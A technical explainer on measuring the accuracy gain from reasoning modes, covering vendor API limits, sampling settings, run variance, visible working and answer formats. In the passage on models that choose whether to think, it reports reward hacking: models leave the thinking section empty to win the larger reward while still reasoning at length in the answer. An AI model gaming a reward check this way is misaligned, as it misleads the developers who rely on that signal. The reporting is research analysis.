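The rule for GPT-6 comes from OpenAI's guide to that family. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level, so an evaluator can't set their temperature. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also lack the level, and if the same rule applies to them, an evaluator can't change their sampling settings either.

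A setting that evaluators can't change is one less thing to control only if the vendor uses the same hidden value with thinking on and off. Anthropic publishes a default top_p of 0.99 for its recent models, with no separate figure for each mode. If a vendor sampled at a temperature of 1 with thinking and 0.7 without, two requests that differed only in the thinking setting would also differ in temperature. Leaving the sampling settings out of both requests therefore doesn't guarantee that the model samples the same way in both modes.

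GPT-6.1 Terra allows a partial check, because an evaluator can vary the temperature and top_p while thinking is off. Suppose the model scores 75% with thinking on, and between 38% and 41% with thinking off across a wide range of settings. If the hidden values for the thinking-on run fall within the tested range, the model would also score about 38% to 41% at those values without thinking, so turning thinking on adds about 34 to 37 points. Other parts of the bundle could still contribute to this gain, but a mismatch in sampling settings could change it by only a few points.

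Evaluators have had more freedom with some other vendors' models. In the experiment described above, Salah and Muneer varied the temperature of xAI's Grok-4.1 with reasoning both on and off, which isn't possible with the current Claude and GPT-6 models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have published the weights of many of their models. An evaluator who runs one of those models directly can choose the sampling settings in both modes, whatever the company's hosted API allows.

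Switching tools on and off is usually easier, because the evaluator can leave them out of the request. But some interfaces restrict how tools and reasoning can be combined. In Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept function calls (tool calls that the user's own program carries out) only with effort "none", so an evaluator can't do the run with both reasoning and tools there. Responses, the newer interface, accepts that combination, but OpenAI says that reasoning models perform better in Responses, so moving only one run there would introduce another difference. The evaluator should use Responses for all four runs.

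On Opus 5, a response with a forced tool call starts with the call and contains no thinking before it. An evaluator who forces a call to equalise tool use between two runs therefore removes, from that step of the thinking-on run, the reasoning that the experiment is meant to test.

### Why vendors hide the chain

Anthropic says its summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". When OpenAI introduced o1, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as reasons for not showing it. According to OpenAI's current guide, the API also guards against distillation, which means training another model on a model's output, by removing stored reasoning from a conversation when the user switches to a different model family, a less capable model or another organisation.

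The restrictions rule out tests of a chain's content like the one Wang and Reid ran on open-weight models. Claude returns its full reasoning only in encrypted form. In a conversation with tools, the user has to send that encrypted copy back unchanged, and if the text field beside it was empty, the API ignores anything the user writes there. OpenAI encrypts its reasoning similarly. An evaluator therefore can't shorten a chain, change a number in it or replace it with dots.

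All three vendors report how many reasoning tokens a response used, but an evaluator can't tell from the count whether the chain of thought contained a calculation, a repeated attempt or text that didn't affect the answer.

### Changes that produce no error

When an API rejects a request, the evaluator at least knows that a setting did not apply. Other changes happen without a warning, and many of them come from defaults. Suppose an evaluator sends the same question to three generations of Claude Opus and specifies neither thinking nor effort:

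| Model | What the request runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No thinking, high effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive thinking, high effort |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Adaptive thinking, medium effort |

The evaluator changed only the model name, but the three scores would combine differences between the models with two changes in the defaults.

OpenAI's default effort level has also changed between models. According to RubyDoc.info's *Class: OpenAI::Models::Reasoning*, which documents OpenAI's Ruby library, GPT-5.1 defaults to "none" and earlier models default to medium. The default returned to medium with GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's changelog entry of 24 April 2026. The default can also determine whether a request works. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum reports that GPT-5.4 accepts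 a temperature setting when the request doesn't specify an effort level, but GPT-5.5 does not.

With adaptive thinking, the amount of reasoning can also vary within a single run. Anthropic states that no effort level guarantees thinking on every request. When Claude works with tools, most of the thinking typically comes after the user's message, and Claude can skip it on steps that only process tool results, even at max effort. Thinking also tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer. A long software task run with thinking on may therefore contain many steps without thinking.

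The wording of the prompt can change how often the model thinks. Anthropic suggests "Think carefully before responding" to encourage thinking, so a benchmark prompt with a similar phrase may also increase it. Telling the model not to think does not reliably stop it. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still thought at medium effort or above when told "Answer directly without deliberating."

The Claude API also silently disables thinking for a request if a program changes the thinking setting in the middle of a turn. Anthropic treats a series of tool calls and results as one turn, which ends when the model completes its response. Anthropic recommends checking whether the response contains a thinking block, but with adaptive thinking, a missing block could also mean that the model skipped thinking. The evaluator needs a log of the requests to tell these cases apart.

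In longer conversations, an API may discard reasoning from earlier steps. By default, OpenAI's API passes reasoning from previous turns back to GPT-5.6 models but not to earlier ones. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the API removes a piece of reasoning if any text before it is edited. A program that shortens an old tool result to save space could therefore delete the plan the model made after reading it. Evaluators can check for such removals in OpenAI's "input_transformations" field. On recent Claude models, a similar edit can make the API reject the request. Switching from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 drops the earlier reasoning without an error, because Opus 5.5 can't read it.

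OpenAI lets a program change the effort level of GPT-6 models during a conversation, but the effort field in the response still shows the original level. An evaluator who reads only that field could label a high-effort answer as low effort.

Third-party routers, which offer many vendors' models through one interface, can also change the settings an evaluator chooses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes a token budget and has no effort setting. A router that offers "high effort" on that model must convert that label into a number of tokens, and two routers may choose different numbers. An evaluator who needs to know the budget can check the router's documentation or send the request directly to Anthropic.

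An evaluator can prevent some of these problems by setting thinking and effort explicitly in every request. For the rest, the evaluator needs to record each answer's reasoning tokens, other output tokens, tool calls and the reason the model stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI report when a response hits the token limit, so the evaluator can separate cut-off answers from wrong ones.

### Which comparisons are possible

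The restrictions leave some experiments open on current models and close others completely:

| Comparison | Where it is possible | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on and off, without tools | Claude Sonnet 5; Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 up to high effort; GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna; Gemini 2.5 Flash | The newest and most capable models have no off switch |
| All four combinations of thinking and tools | The same models except Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 still writes notes between tool calls |
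| More and less thinking | Almost every model with a thinking mode | Effort may also change answers and tool calls |
| Thinking on and off at a chosen temperature | No current Claude or GPT-6 model | At most, the temperature is adjustable with thinking off |
| Chains of an exact length | No Claude, GPT or Gemini model | Effort levels and token budgets are only approximate |
| Chains of equal length with different content | Open-weight models | Vendors encrypt the chain on closed models |
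| Thinking off with a prefilled answer | Claude 4.5 models | Later Claude models reject prefilled answers |

Claude Sonnet 5 presents the fewest obstacles to an experiment on reasoning and tools. The evaluator can turn thinking on or off at the same effort level, add or remove tools, and ask for a particular answer length in the prompt. The model rejects custom sampling settings in both modes. GPT-6.1 Terra lets the evaluator test how sensitive the thinking-off score is to sampling, but turning thinking off also changes the effort level, because "none" is itself an effort level. Results from either model may not carry over to a newer one.

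On Opus 5.5, an evaluator can still run the model with and without tools while the thinking mode is on. In the worked example, the model scores 75% with tools and 55% without them, but neither run measures its accuracy without reasoning. Even if reasoning never lowers accuracy, its effect without tools could be anywhere from 0 to 55 points.

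## Temperature and other sampling settings

If a vendor uses different sampling settings with thinking on and off, part of the accuracy gain may come from those settings. Published experiments suggest this part is usually small. Changing the temperature alone has shifted accuracy by between almost nothing and about 15 points, with the largest changes in small models on short benchmarks.

### How the settings change the next token

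At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit. The sampling software divides the logits by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

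| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The formula does not work at a temperature of 0, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

The top_k setting keeps only the k most likely tokens, so a top_k of 2 removes C. The top_p setting keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1, a top_p of 0.9 keeps A and B, which add up to 91%, while a top_p of 0.95 keeps all three. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

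The settings also affect one another. If the software applies temperature before top_p, a top_p of 0.8 keeps two tokens at temperature 1 but only token A at temperature 0.5, which makes the output at that step as predictable as with greedy decoding.

### Why long chains respond differently

A long chain has more chances for errors. Suppose each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a serious mistake. A 200-token answer would avoid all such mistakes 82% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain would do so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Long chains can succeed only if serious mistakes are much rarer than this or if the model corrects them. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, so a low temperature seems better for long chains.

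But at low temperatures, reasoning models often get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on AIME problems, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. QwQ-32B looped in only 4%, but a small model trained on its output looped in 30%. That small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

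Pipis and colleagues explain some loops with a simple model. Suppose that at one point, 70% of the training examples take the correct next step and 30% go back to earlier steps. If the language model cannot distinguish the correct step from four others, it spreads the 70% evenly and gives each of the five a probability of 14%. Going back is then the most likely choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time the model returns to this point. Sampling at temperature 1 takes the correct step about one time in seven, so the model eventually escapes the loop. Sampling does not fix the underlying error, though, and the small models' chains stayed longer than necessary even at high temperatures.

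Setting the temperature to 0 in both modes may handicap the thinking-on run more than the thinking-off run. In one test in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased the accuracy of a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B from 60.6% to 65.0%. The share of responses that looped fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, and the share that hit the token limit fell from 26.2% to 13.2%. The accuracy of a compressed 8-billion-parameter version stayed at 16% to 17%, and it looped almost every time at both temperatures.

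Raising the sampling temperature does not always improve results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, which has no thinking mode, solved 66.7% of a set of 60 maths problems with greedy decoding and 60.0% at temperature 0.6, where its written working was longer. In *Amplify Adjacent Token Differences* (2025), models trained to write long chains did best at temperatures between 0.6 and 0.8 and worse at lower or higher ones.

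### Recommended settings for each mode

Developers of open-weight models publish recommended settings, and these can differ between modes. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, recommends the following, with a top_k of 20 throughout:

| Model | Use | Temperature | top_p | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | Not given |
| | Non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | Not given |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Thinking, general tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 |
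| | Thinking, precise coding | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0 |
| | Non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

In the three-token example, Qwen3.6-27B's general thinking settings give C a 9% chance of being sampled, while its non-thinking settings remove C and give A 81% and B 19%.

The settings also differ in presence penalty, which lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared in the text. If token A had appeared, a penalty of 1.5 would cut its logit from 2 to 0.5, below B's. Such a large penalty could plausibly hurt a maths answer that needs to repeat numbers and symbols. If so, following the recommendations would lower the thinking-off score and make reasoning look more useful.

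Salah and Muneer report that DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for R1. R1 always reasons, so it has no non-thinking setting to compare. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers usually recommend a temperature between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models.

Recommended settings can be inconsistent even for one model. A user pointed out that Qwen's page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave two sets of values for reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode. One had a top_p of 0.95 and a presence penalty of 1.5, and the other had a top_p of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 2.0. The page later gave the same values in both places, but evaluators who followed it earlier may have used either set.

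*Thinking to Recall* (2026), a study of how reasoning helps models remember facts, used Qwen's recommended sampling settings for Qwen3-32B, so temperature and top_p differed between modes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it kept temperature at 1.0 and top_p at 0.95 in both modes. Differences in these two settings could therefore have contributed to the accuracy difference between modes for Qwen but not for Gemini.

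Testing each mode at its recommended settings shows what a user who follows the developer's advice would get. Using the same settings for both modes isolates the effect of reasoning better, but those settings may suit one mode more than the other. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can run both modes at each mode's recommended settings. The four scores show the effect of reasoning under each set of settings, and whether the choice of settings changes it.

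### The Grok-4.1 experiment

Salah and Muneer's test of Grok-4.1 varied both temperature and reasoning. It used 39 problems from AMO-Bench, a set of 50 original problems, leaving out 11 whose answers a program could not grade. One prompt gave only the problem and the answer format, and the other added "Solve this step by step." The two prompts, four temperatures, and reasoning on or off made 16 combinations. The model answered each problem once per combination, for a total of 624 responses.

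The results below combine the two prompts:

| Temperature | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 78 (9.0%) | 42 of 78 (53.8%) | 44.9 points | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 6 of 78 (7.7%) | 44 of 78 (56.4%) | 48.7 points | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 78 (9.0%) | 43 of 78 (55.1%) | 46.2 points | 6.1 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 78 (3.8%) | 43 of 78 (55.1%) | 51.3 points | 14.3 |

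Salah and Muneer conclude from the rising ratio that the benefit of reasoning grows with temperature, and they suggest that reasoning keeps the model coherent when its output is more random. The rise depends on too few correct answers without reasoning to support this. If temperature had no effect, ten correct answers would still split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. The ratio is also about the same at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and it would have been 8.6 at temperature 1 with two more correct answers without reasoning.

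The difference between temperatures 0 and 1 grew by 6.4 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. The result is therefore consistent with no interaction between temperature and reasoning, and also with a fairly large one in either direction. These calculations treat the 78 responses as independent, although each problem appears twice.

The finding about prompts has the same weakness. With reasoning on, the plain prompt did better at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.7, and the step-by-step prompt did better at 1.0, but the gaps were only two or three problems out of 39.

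The grading method affected measured accuracy more than temperature did. Accuracy was 22% to 24% with automatic grading and 29% to 32% after the researchers checked all 624 responses by hand. The automatic grader had missed correct answers that were incompletely formatted or written in an equivalent form. Even after the manual check, only 23 of the 312 responses without reasoning were correct, so most of the corrections were probably to responses with reasoning. If so, automatic grading alone would have shown a smaller accuracy gap between the modes.

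It is also unclear whether the temperature setting worked with reasoning on. xAI's API reference, *Chat Completions*, marks presence penalties and some other settings as unsupported by reasoning models, but not temperature or top_p. This suggests that the API accepts those two settings but doesn't prove that the model uses them while it reasons. The requests also went through OpenRouter, a third-party router, which could have changed them. Accuracy with reasoning was almost the same at every temperature, as it would be if the system ignored the setting.

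An evaluator could check whether a system applies the temperature setting by sending it one question many times at temperature 0 and many times at temperature 1. If the answers and the number of reasoning tokens vary as much at 0 as at 1, the system is probably ignoring the setting.

The exact model is also uncertain. The study names only Grok-4.1, but OpenRouter lists the model with a reasoning switch as *Grok 4.1 Fast*. Willison (2025) reported that its predecessor, Grok 4 Fast, used the same weights with reasoning on and off. According to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, the current guide to the Grok models, reasoning cannot be turned off in Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them.

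### What temperature does to average accuracy

Before reasoning models became common, temperature seemed to matter little for problem solving. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine models with five prompting methods and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1. Those models did not write the long chains of thought that make looping a problem.

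Average accuracy can stay the same across temperatures while accuracy on individual questions changes. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over 1,024 attempts per question was nearly identical across temperatures on five benchmarks. Most of the questions the model could solve were easy at any temperature. The paper also reports that some hard questions are solvable only at certain temperatures, but its main example had two correct answers in 1,024 attempts at one temperature and none at another, which could easily be chance.

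Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, give stronger evidence, typically from 1,500 attempts per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They found that the best temperature varies by question. As temperature rises from 0, accuracy on nearly all questions either starts at 100% and falls, or starts at 0%, rises to a peak and then falls. The starting point is 100% or 0% because a fully deterministic model gives the same answer every time. Some questions that a model usually solves with a little randomness therefore count as complete failures at temperature 0.

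Other experiments have found larger effects on average accuracy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three maths benchmarks. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top_p moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores. Some of the movement was noise, because ten-run averages on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 would probably spread over 5 or 6 points across eleven temperatures even if temperature had no effect.

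*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which models wrote code for 1,000 mechanical simulations. Without reasoning, two Gemma 4 models scored about the same at every temperature from 0 to 1, while the other models got worse as the temperature rose. Ministral-3 14B's score fell the most, from 54% to 42%. With medium reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b improved at higher temperatures.

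### Variation between identical runs

Two runs of a benchmark can give different scores even with the same settings. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points across ten runs. Two single runs of such a model could therefore differ by up to about 17 points by chance, using a 95% range. Comparing ten-run averages instead would reduce this to about 5.5 points. Scores vary less on larger benchmarks. In *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), the standard deviation over eight runs was below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on the science benchmark GPQA, and below 0.5 on the others.

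A temperature of 0 does not remove all variation between runs. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the type and number of chips and on the batch size, which is how many requests the chips process together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the next word was "know" in one run, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another run, the next word was "have", with a probability of 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". The rest of the chain can then differ too.

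Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in points, with a common 16-bit number format:

| Model | Reasoning model? | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.60 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1.71 | 0.83 |
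| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.92 | 0.94 |

The reasoning models varied more, especially on AIME, although they are also different models with a much higher token limit. A more precise 32-bit number format removed nearly all the variation. Customers of a closed API can't choose the number format or the batch size. Some APIs offer a seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, but xAI promises only a "best effort" at identical results.

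More reasoning does not seem to make scores more consistent between runs. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), scores still varied at temperature 0, and raising the reasoning effort did not reduce the variation. An evaluator therefore needs to run both modes repeatedly at any temperature.

### How large a sampling artefact could be

In Salah and Muneer's results, mismatched temperatures could change the large gap between reasoning on and off by at most 7.7 points, and some of that difference is noise. The gap is largest, at 52.6 points, when the temperature is 0.4 with reasoning on and 1.0 with it off. It is smallest, at 44.9 points, when both temperatures are 0.

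Gerstmayr and colleagues found that thinking mode had much smaller effects, so sampling could matter more. They ran models at temperature 0 without thinking and at the default temperature, usually about 1, with thinking. Gemma 4 26B gained the most, rising 9 points from 66% to 75%. Sampling probably explains little of that gain, because temperature barely changed the model's score without thinking. Thinking also raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 8.4 points, with low effort used as the non-thinking setting. Part of that gain may depend on the higher temperature, because the model's score at medium effort rose with temperature. Two Qwen models scored more than 4 points lower with thinking on. Ministral-3 lost 12 points from temperature alone, which is larger than any of these effects.

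A vendor's hidden settings may differ much less between modes than temperatures of 0 and 1 do. Qwen's recommended temperatures for Qwen3-32B, for example, differ by only 0.1. If the modes' scores differ by 35 points, sampling would probably account for a few points, and even the largest effect in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, 15 points, would leave 20 unexplained. A difference of 5 or 10 points could come entirely from sampling, unless the evaluator has shown that the model's score barely changes with temperature and top_p.

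## Comparison runs that still reason: visible working, answer length and format

Turning a thinking mode off removes the separate chain of thought, but the model can still reason in its visible answer, so a thinking-off score often includes some of the benefit of reasoning. If the prompt or output format stops the model from showing its work, that score can drop sharply, which makes the gain from the thinking mode look larger even though the mode itself hasn't changed. These effects can exceed 20 points, well above what different sampling settings usually produce.

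### Reasoning with thinking off

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran the hybrid model Qwen3-8B on three benchmarks in both modes:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Tokens, thinking on | Tokens, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 24.0% | 11,395 | 4,062 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8% | 82.9% | 4,384 | 958 |
| GPQA | 59.1% | 47.9% | 7,451 | 1,365 |

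On AIME 2024, the model scored 39 points higher with thinking on, but its thinking-off answers still averaged about 4,060 tokens. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so the answer itself accounts for only a few of those tokens.

The researchers used another model, gpt-oss-20b, to check answers from three sizes of Qwen3 for reasoning. It found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the thinking-off answers, depending on the model and benchmark. In one AIME answer, Qwen3-8B wrote "Wait — this is not correct" partway through but still ended with the wrong number.

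Qwen3-8B backtracked much less with thinking off. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared 184 times in its thinking-off AIME answers and 12,184 times with thinking on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, never used these words. It averaged 1,729 tokens per AIME answer and scored 6.7%. That score doesn't show what Qwen3-8B would get without any reasoning, because the two models differ in much more than their answer style.

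Wang and colleagues describe the visible reasoning as a leak from the thinking mode, but prompting may have caused some of it, since the prompt in their published example told the model to reason step by step. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) calls the thinking-off setting "a softened form of thinking". It also found that the thinking-off answers of released hybrid models were longer than an ordinary model's answers and contained words of this kind.

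A thinking-off run with visible working does not measure Y(0, s, v, t), the accuracy without reasoning, because the model still writes a chain of thought in its answer.

### How training moves reasoning into the answer

How much a model reasons with thinking off depends partly on its training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in both modes, using two recipes. The original recipe mixed examples with and without thinking. The revised one used more examples and taught the model to think before teaching it to switch modes.

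| Benchmark | Recipe | Thinking on | Thinking off | Tokens, thinking off | Mode effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-STEM | Original | 84.7% | 81.0% | 2,014 | 3.7 points |
| | Revised | 84.7% | 60.6% | 957 | 24.1 points |
| MATH-500 | Original | 85.9% | 63.2% | 1,086 | 22.7 points |
| | Revised | 86.8% | 63.6% | 586 | 23.2 points |

On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and maths questions, the accuracy gain from thinking mode was more than six times as large under the revised recipe. The thinking-on score did not change, but the thinking-off answers became half as long and much less accurate. On MATH-500, the thinking-off answers also became about half as long but lost no accuracy. The length of a thinking-off answer can therefore indicate that the model is reasoning, but not how much the reasoning helps.

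Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason in its answer even when developers want it to skip reasoning. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose whether to think. To save tokens, developers often reward such a model more for a correct answer without thinking than for a correct answer with it. The training program usually identifies the mode by checking whether the thinking section is empty, so a model can earn the larger reward by leaving that section empty and writing a long chain of thought in the answer.

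After its first stage of training, a model called AutoThink averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024 in its "non-thinking" responses and 11,976 in its thinking responses. An evaluator who sorted these responses by whether the thinking section was empty would have compared two sets of long chains of reasoning.

Gan and colleagues reduced the problem by setting a separate length limit for each question. They measured how long the model's final answers were when it did think, and penalised any non-thinking response more than twice that length. With this limit, they found hidden chains in fewer than 10% of non-thinking responses on every benchmark they tested.

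Developers can also cause this shift by training a model to score better with thinking off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with thinking off, rewarding correct final answers. The model's thinking-off accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The original model scored 74% with thinking on, so the gap to that score fell from 57 points to 31, although thinking had not become any less useful.

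The longer answers could have been a side effect of new mathematical skill. To test this, Zhu and colleagues compared the original model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) in its two modes and identified the part that differed most. When they reset this part to the original model's values as the trained model wrote its answers, 75% of the accuracy gain disappeared. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from reasoning that the original model could already do with thinking on.

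Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, ran a similar test on three models and three training methods. Reversing the internal shift removed 42% to 79% of the gain in the nine trained versions that had improved and become more like the thinking mode. Applying the shift alone to the untrained models produced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's accuracy gain.

These experiments used small open-weight models, and an evaluator can't repeat them on a closed one. But if the mode effect shrinks between two versions of a closed model, the evaluator can check whether its answers with thinking off have become longer.

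### Three baselines

An evaluator can ask for three kinds of thinking-off answer:

- **Answer only:** the prompt tells the model to give the answer and nothing else.
- **Default answer:** the prompt doesn't mention working, and the model decides how much to write.
- **Requested visible working:** the prompt asks the model to write out its steps before answering.

In the earlier worked example, the model scored 55% with reasoning and no tools, and 40% with neither. Suppose the 40% came from its default answers, and that it would score 30% when told to give only the answer and 48% when asked to show its working. Thinking then adds 25 points over answers only, 15 over default answers and 7 over requested working.

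The 25-point gain is the closest of the three to the full effect of written reasoning. The 15-point gain is what a customer gets by switching the mode on and changing nothing else. The 7-point gain is what the mode adds to ordinary step-by-step prompting, which matters to a customer who could ask for the steps instead.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) of the Wharton School tested all three kinds of prompt in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and asked each one 25 times per prompt. The answer-only prompt was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." The prompt for visible working was "Think step by step." The table shows how much average accuracy changed from the first prompt to the second:

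| Model | Reasoning model? | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 points (not statistically significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 points |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 points |

The other two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gained more than GPT-4o-mini but less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Visible working made little difference to the reasoning models, probably because they had already reasoned before writing the visible answer.

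The third prompt, the default, contained only the question. The models still usually wrote some brief working before they answered, so a default response can be closer to one where the prompt asked for working than to one that gives only the answer. Unlike the other two prompts, the default also didn't require an answer format, so comparing it with either of them changes the format as well as the working.

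Visible working made some models less consistent. When Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions a model got right all 25 times, working step by step still raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10.1 points, but it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2. It introduced occasional errors on questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro otherwise always got right. An evaluator who cares about reliability could therefore judge visible working differently from one who looks at average accuracy.

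The choice of baseline still matters for newer models. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning turned off, solved 39.4% of 33 problems from HMMT, a mathematics tournament for high-school students. With reasoning still off, the model solved 60.6% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in the visible answer. The difference is seven problems, so its exact size is uncertain. But the measured gain from turning thinking on would be about 21 points larger with the first score as the baseline than with the second.

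### Formats that remove the working

Many benchmarks and products require answers in a fixed format that a program can read. A common choice is JSON, which stores text in labelled fields. If the only field is "answer", the model may have nowhere to write its working. If an "explanation" field comes after the answer, the model generates the answer before it explains anything.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in commercial prompts that ask for the conclusion first. Wei and colleagues found with LaMDA that reasoning written after the answer does not help. With a thinking mode on, the model reasons before it writes any of the visible answer, so an answer-first format should do much less harm.

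In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o solved 56% of 100 difficult maths problems when it could write out its steps, but only 17% when it had to use a JSON format with just an answer field. Adding a reasoning field raised this to 59%.

Other models lost little or no accuracy with the answer-only format. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90%, compared with 86% in free text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92% in both. They may have written their working outside the JSON, or they may not have needed any. Counting the tokens in their responses can help an evaluator tell which.

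A format with room for reasoning can still lower accuracy. Fan also tested a long JSON format with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check. As a control, another prompt asked for the same information in ordinary prose:

| Requested output | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with steps | 88.7% | 62.3% |
| Detailed prose | 80.7% | 53.7% |
| Detailed JSON | 52.5% | 34.3% |

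Most of the loss came from the JSON, not the longer instructions. For Haiku, the main cause was a token limit that cut off many of its JSON answers. GPT-4o-mini did not hit the limit, so the format itself seems to have interfered with its reasoning. Both models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned freely first and then converted their solutions to JSON.

To see whether a format changes the mode effect, an evaluator has to test it with thinking on and off. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, did this for six open-weight models and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For Qwen3-8B, the average changes from free text were:

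| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Increase in the mode effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | −5 points | +2 points | 7 points |
| MATH-500 | −8 points | +1 point | 9 points |
| ZebraLogic | −11 points | +1 point | 12 points |

The last column is the thinking-on change minus the thinking-off change. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the gain from thinking would therefore appear 12 points larger with a fixed format than with free text.

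The formats seem to have lowered accuracy partly by shortening the visible working. Across the open-weight models, 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. The models were most likely to get a question wrong that they had answered correctly in free text when the format made the text much shorter or much longer. With thinking on, the models could work out the answer before following the format.

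With thinking off, the newer closed models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano averaged 1 to 3 points higher when the prompt asked for a fixed format. GPT-5.4-nano gained 7 to 14 points on ZebraLogic, where the format seemed to make it work through the clues more reliably. A format like that would make the measured gain from thinking mode smaller.

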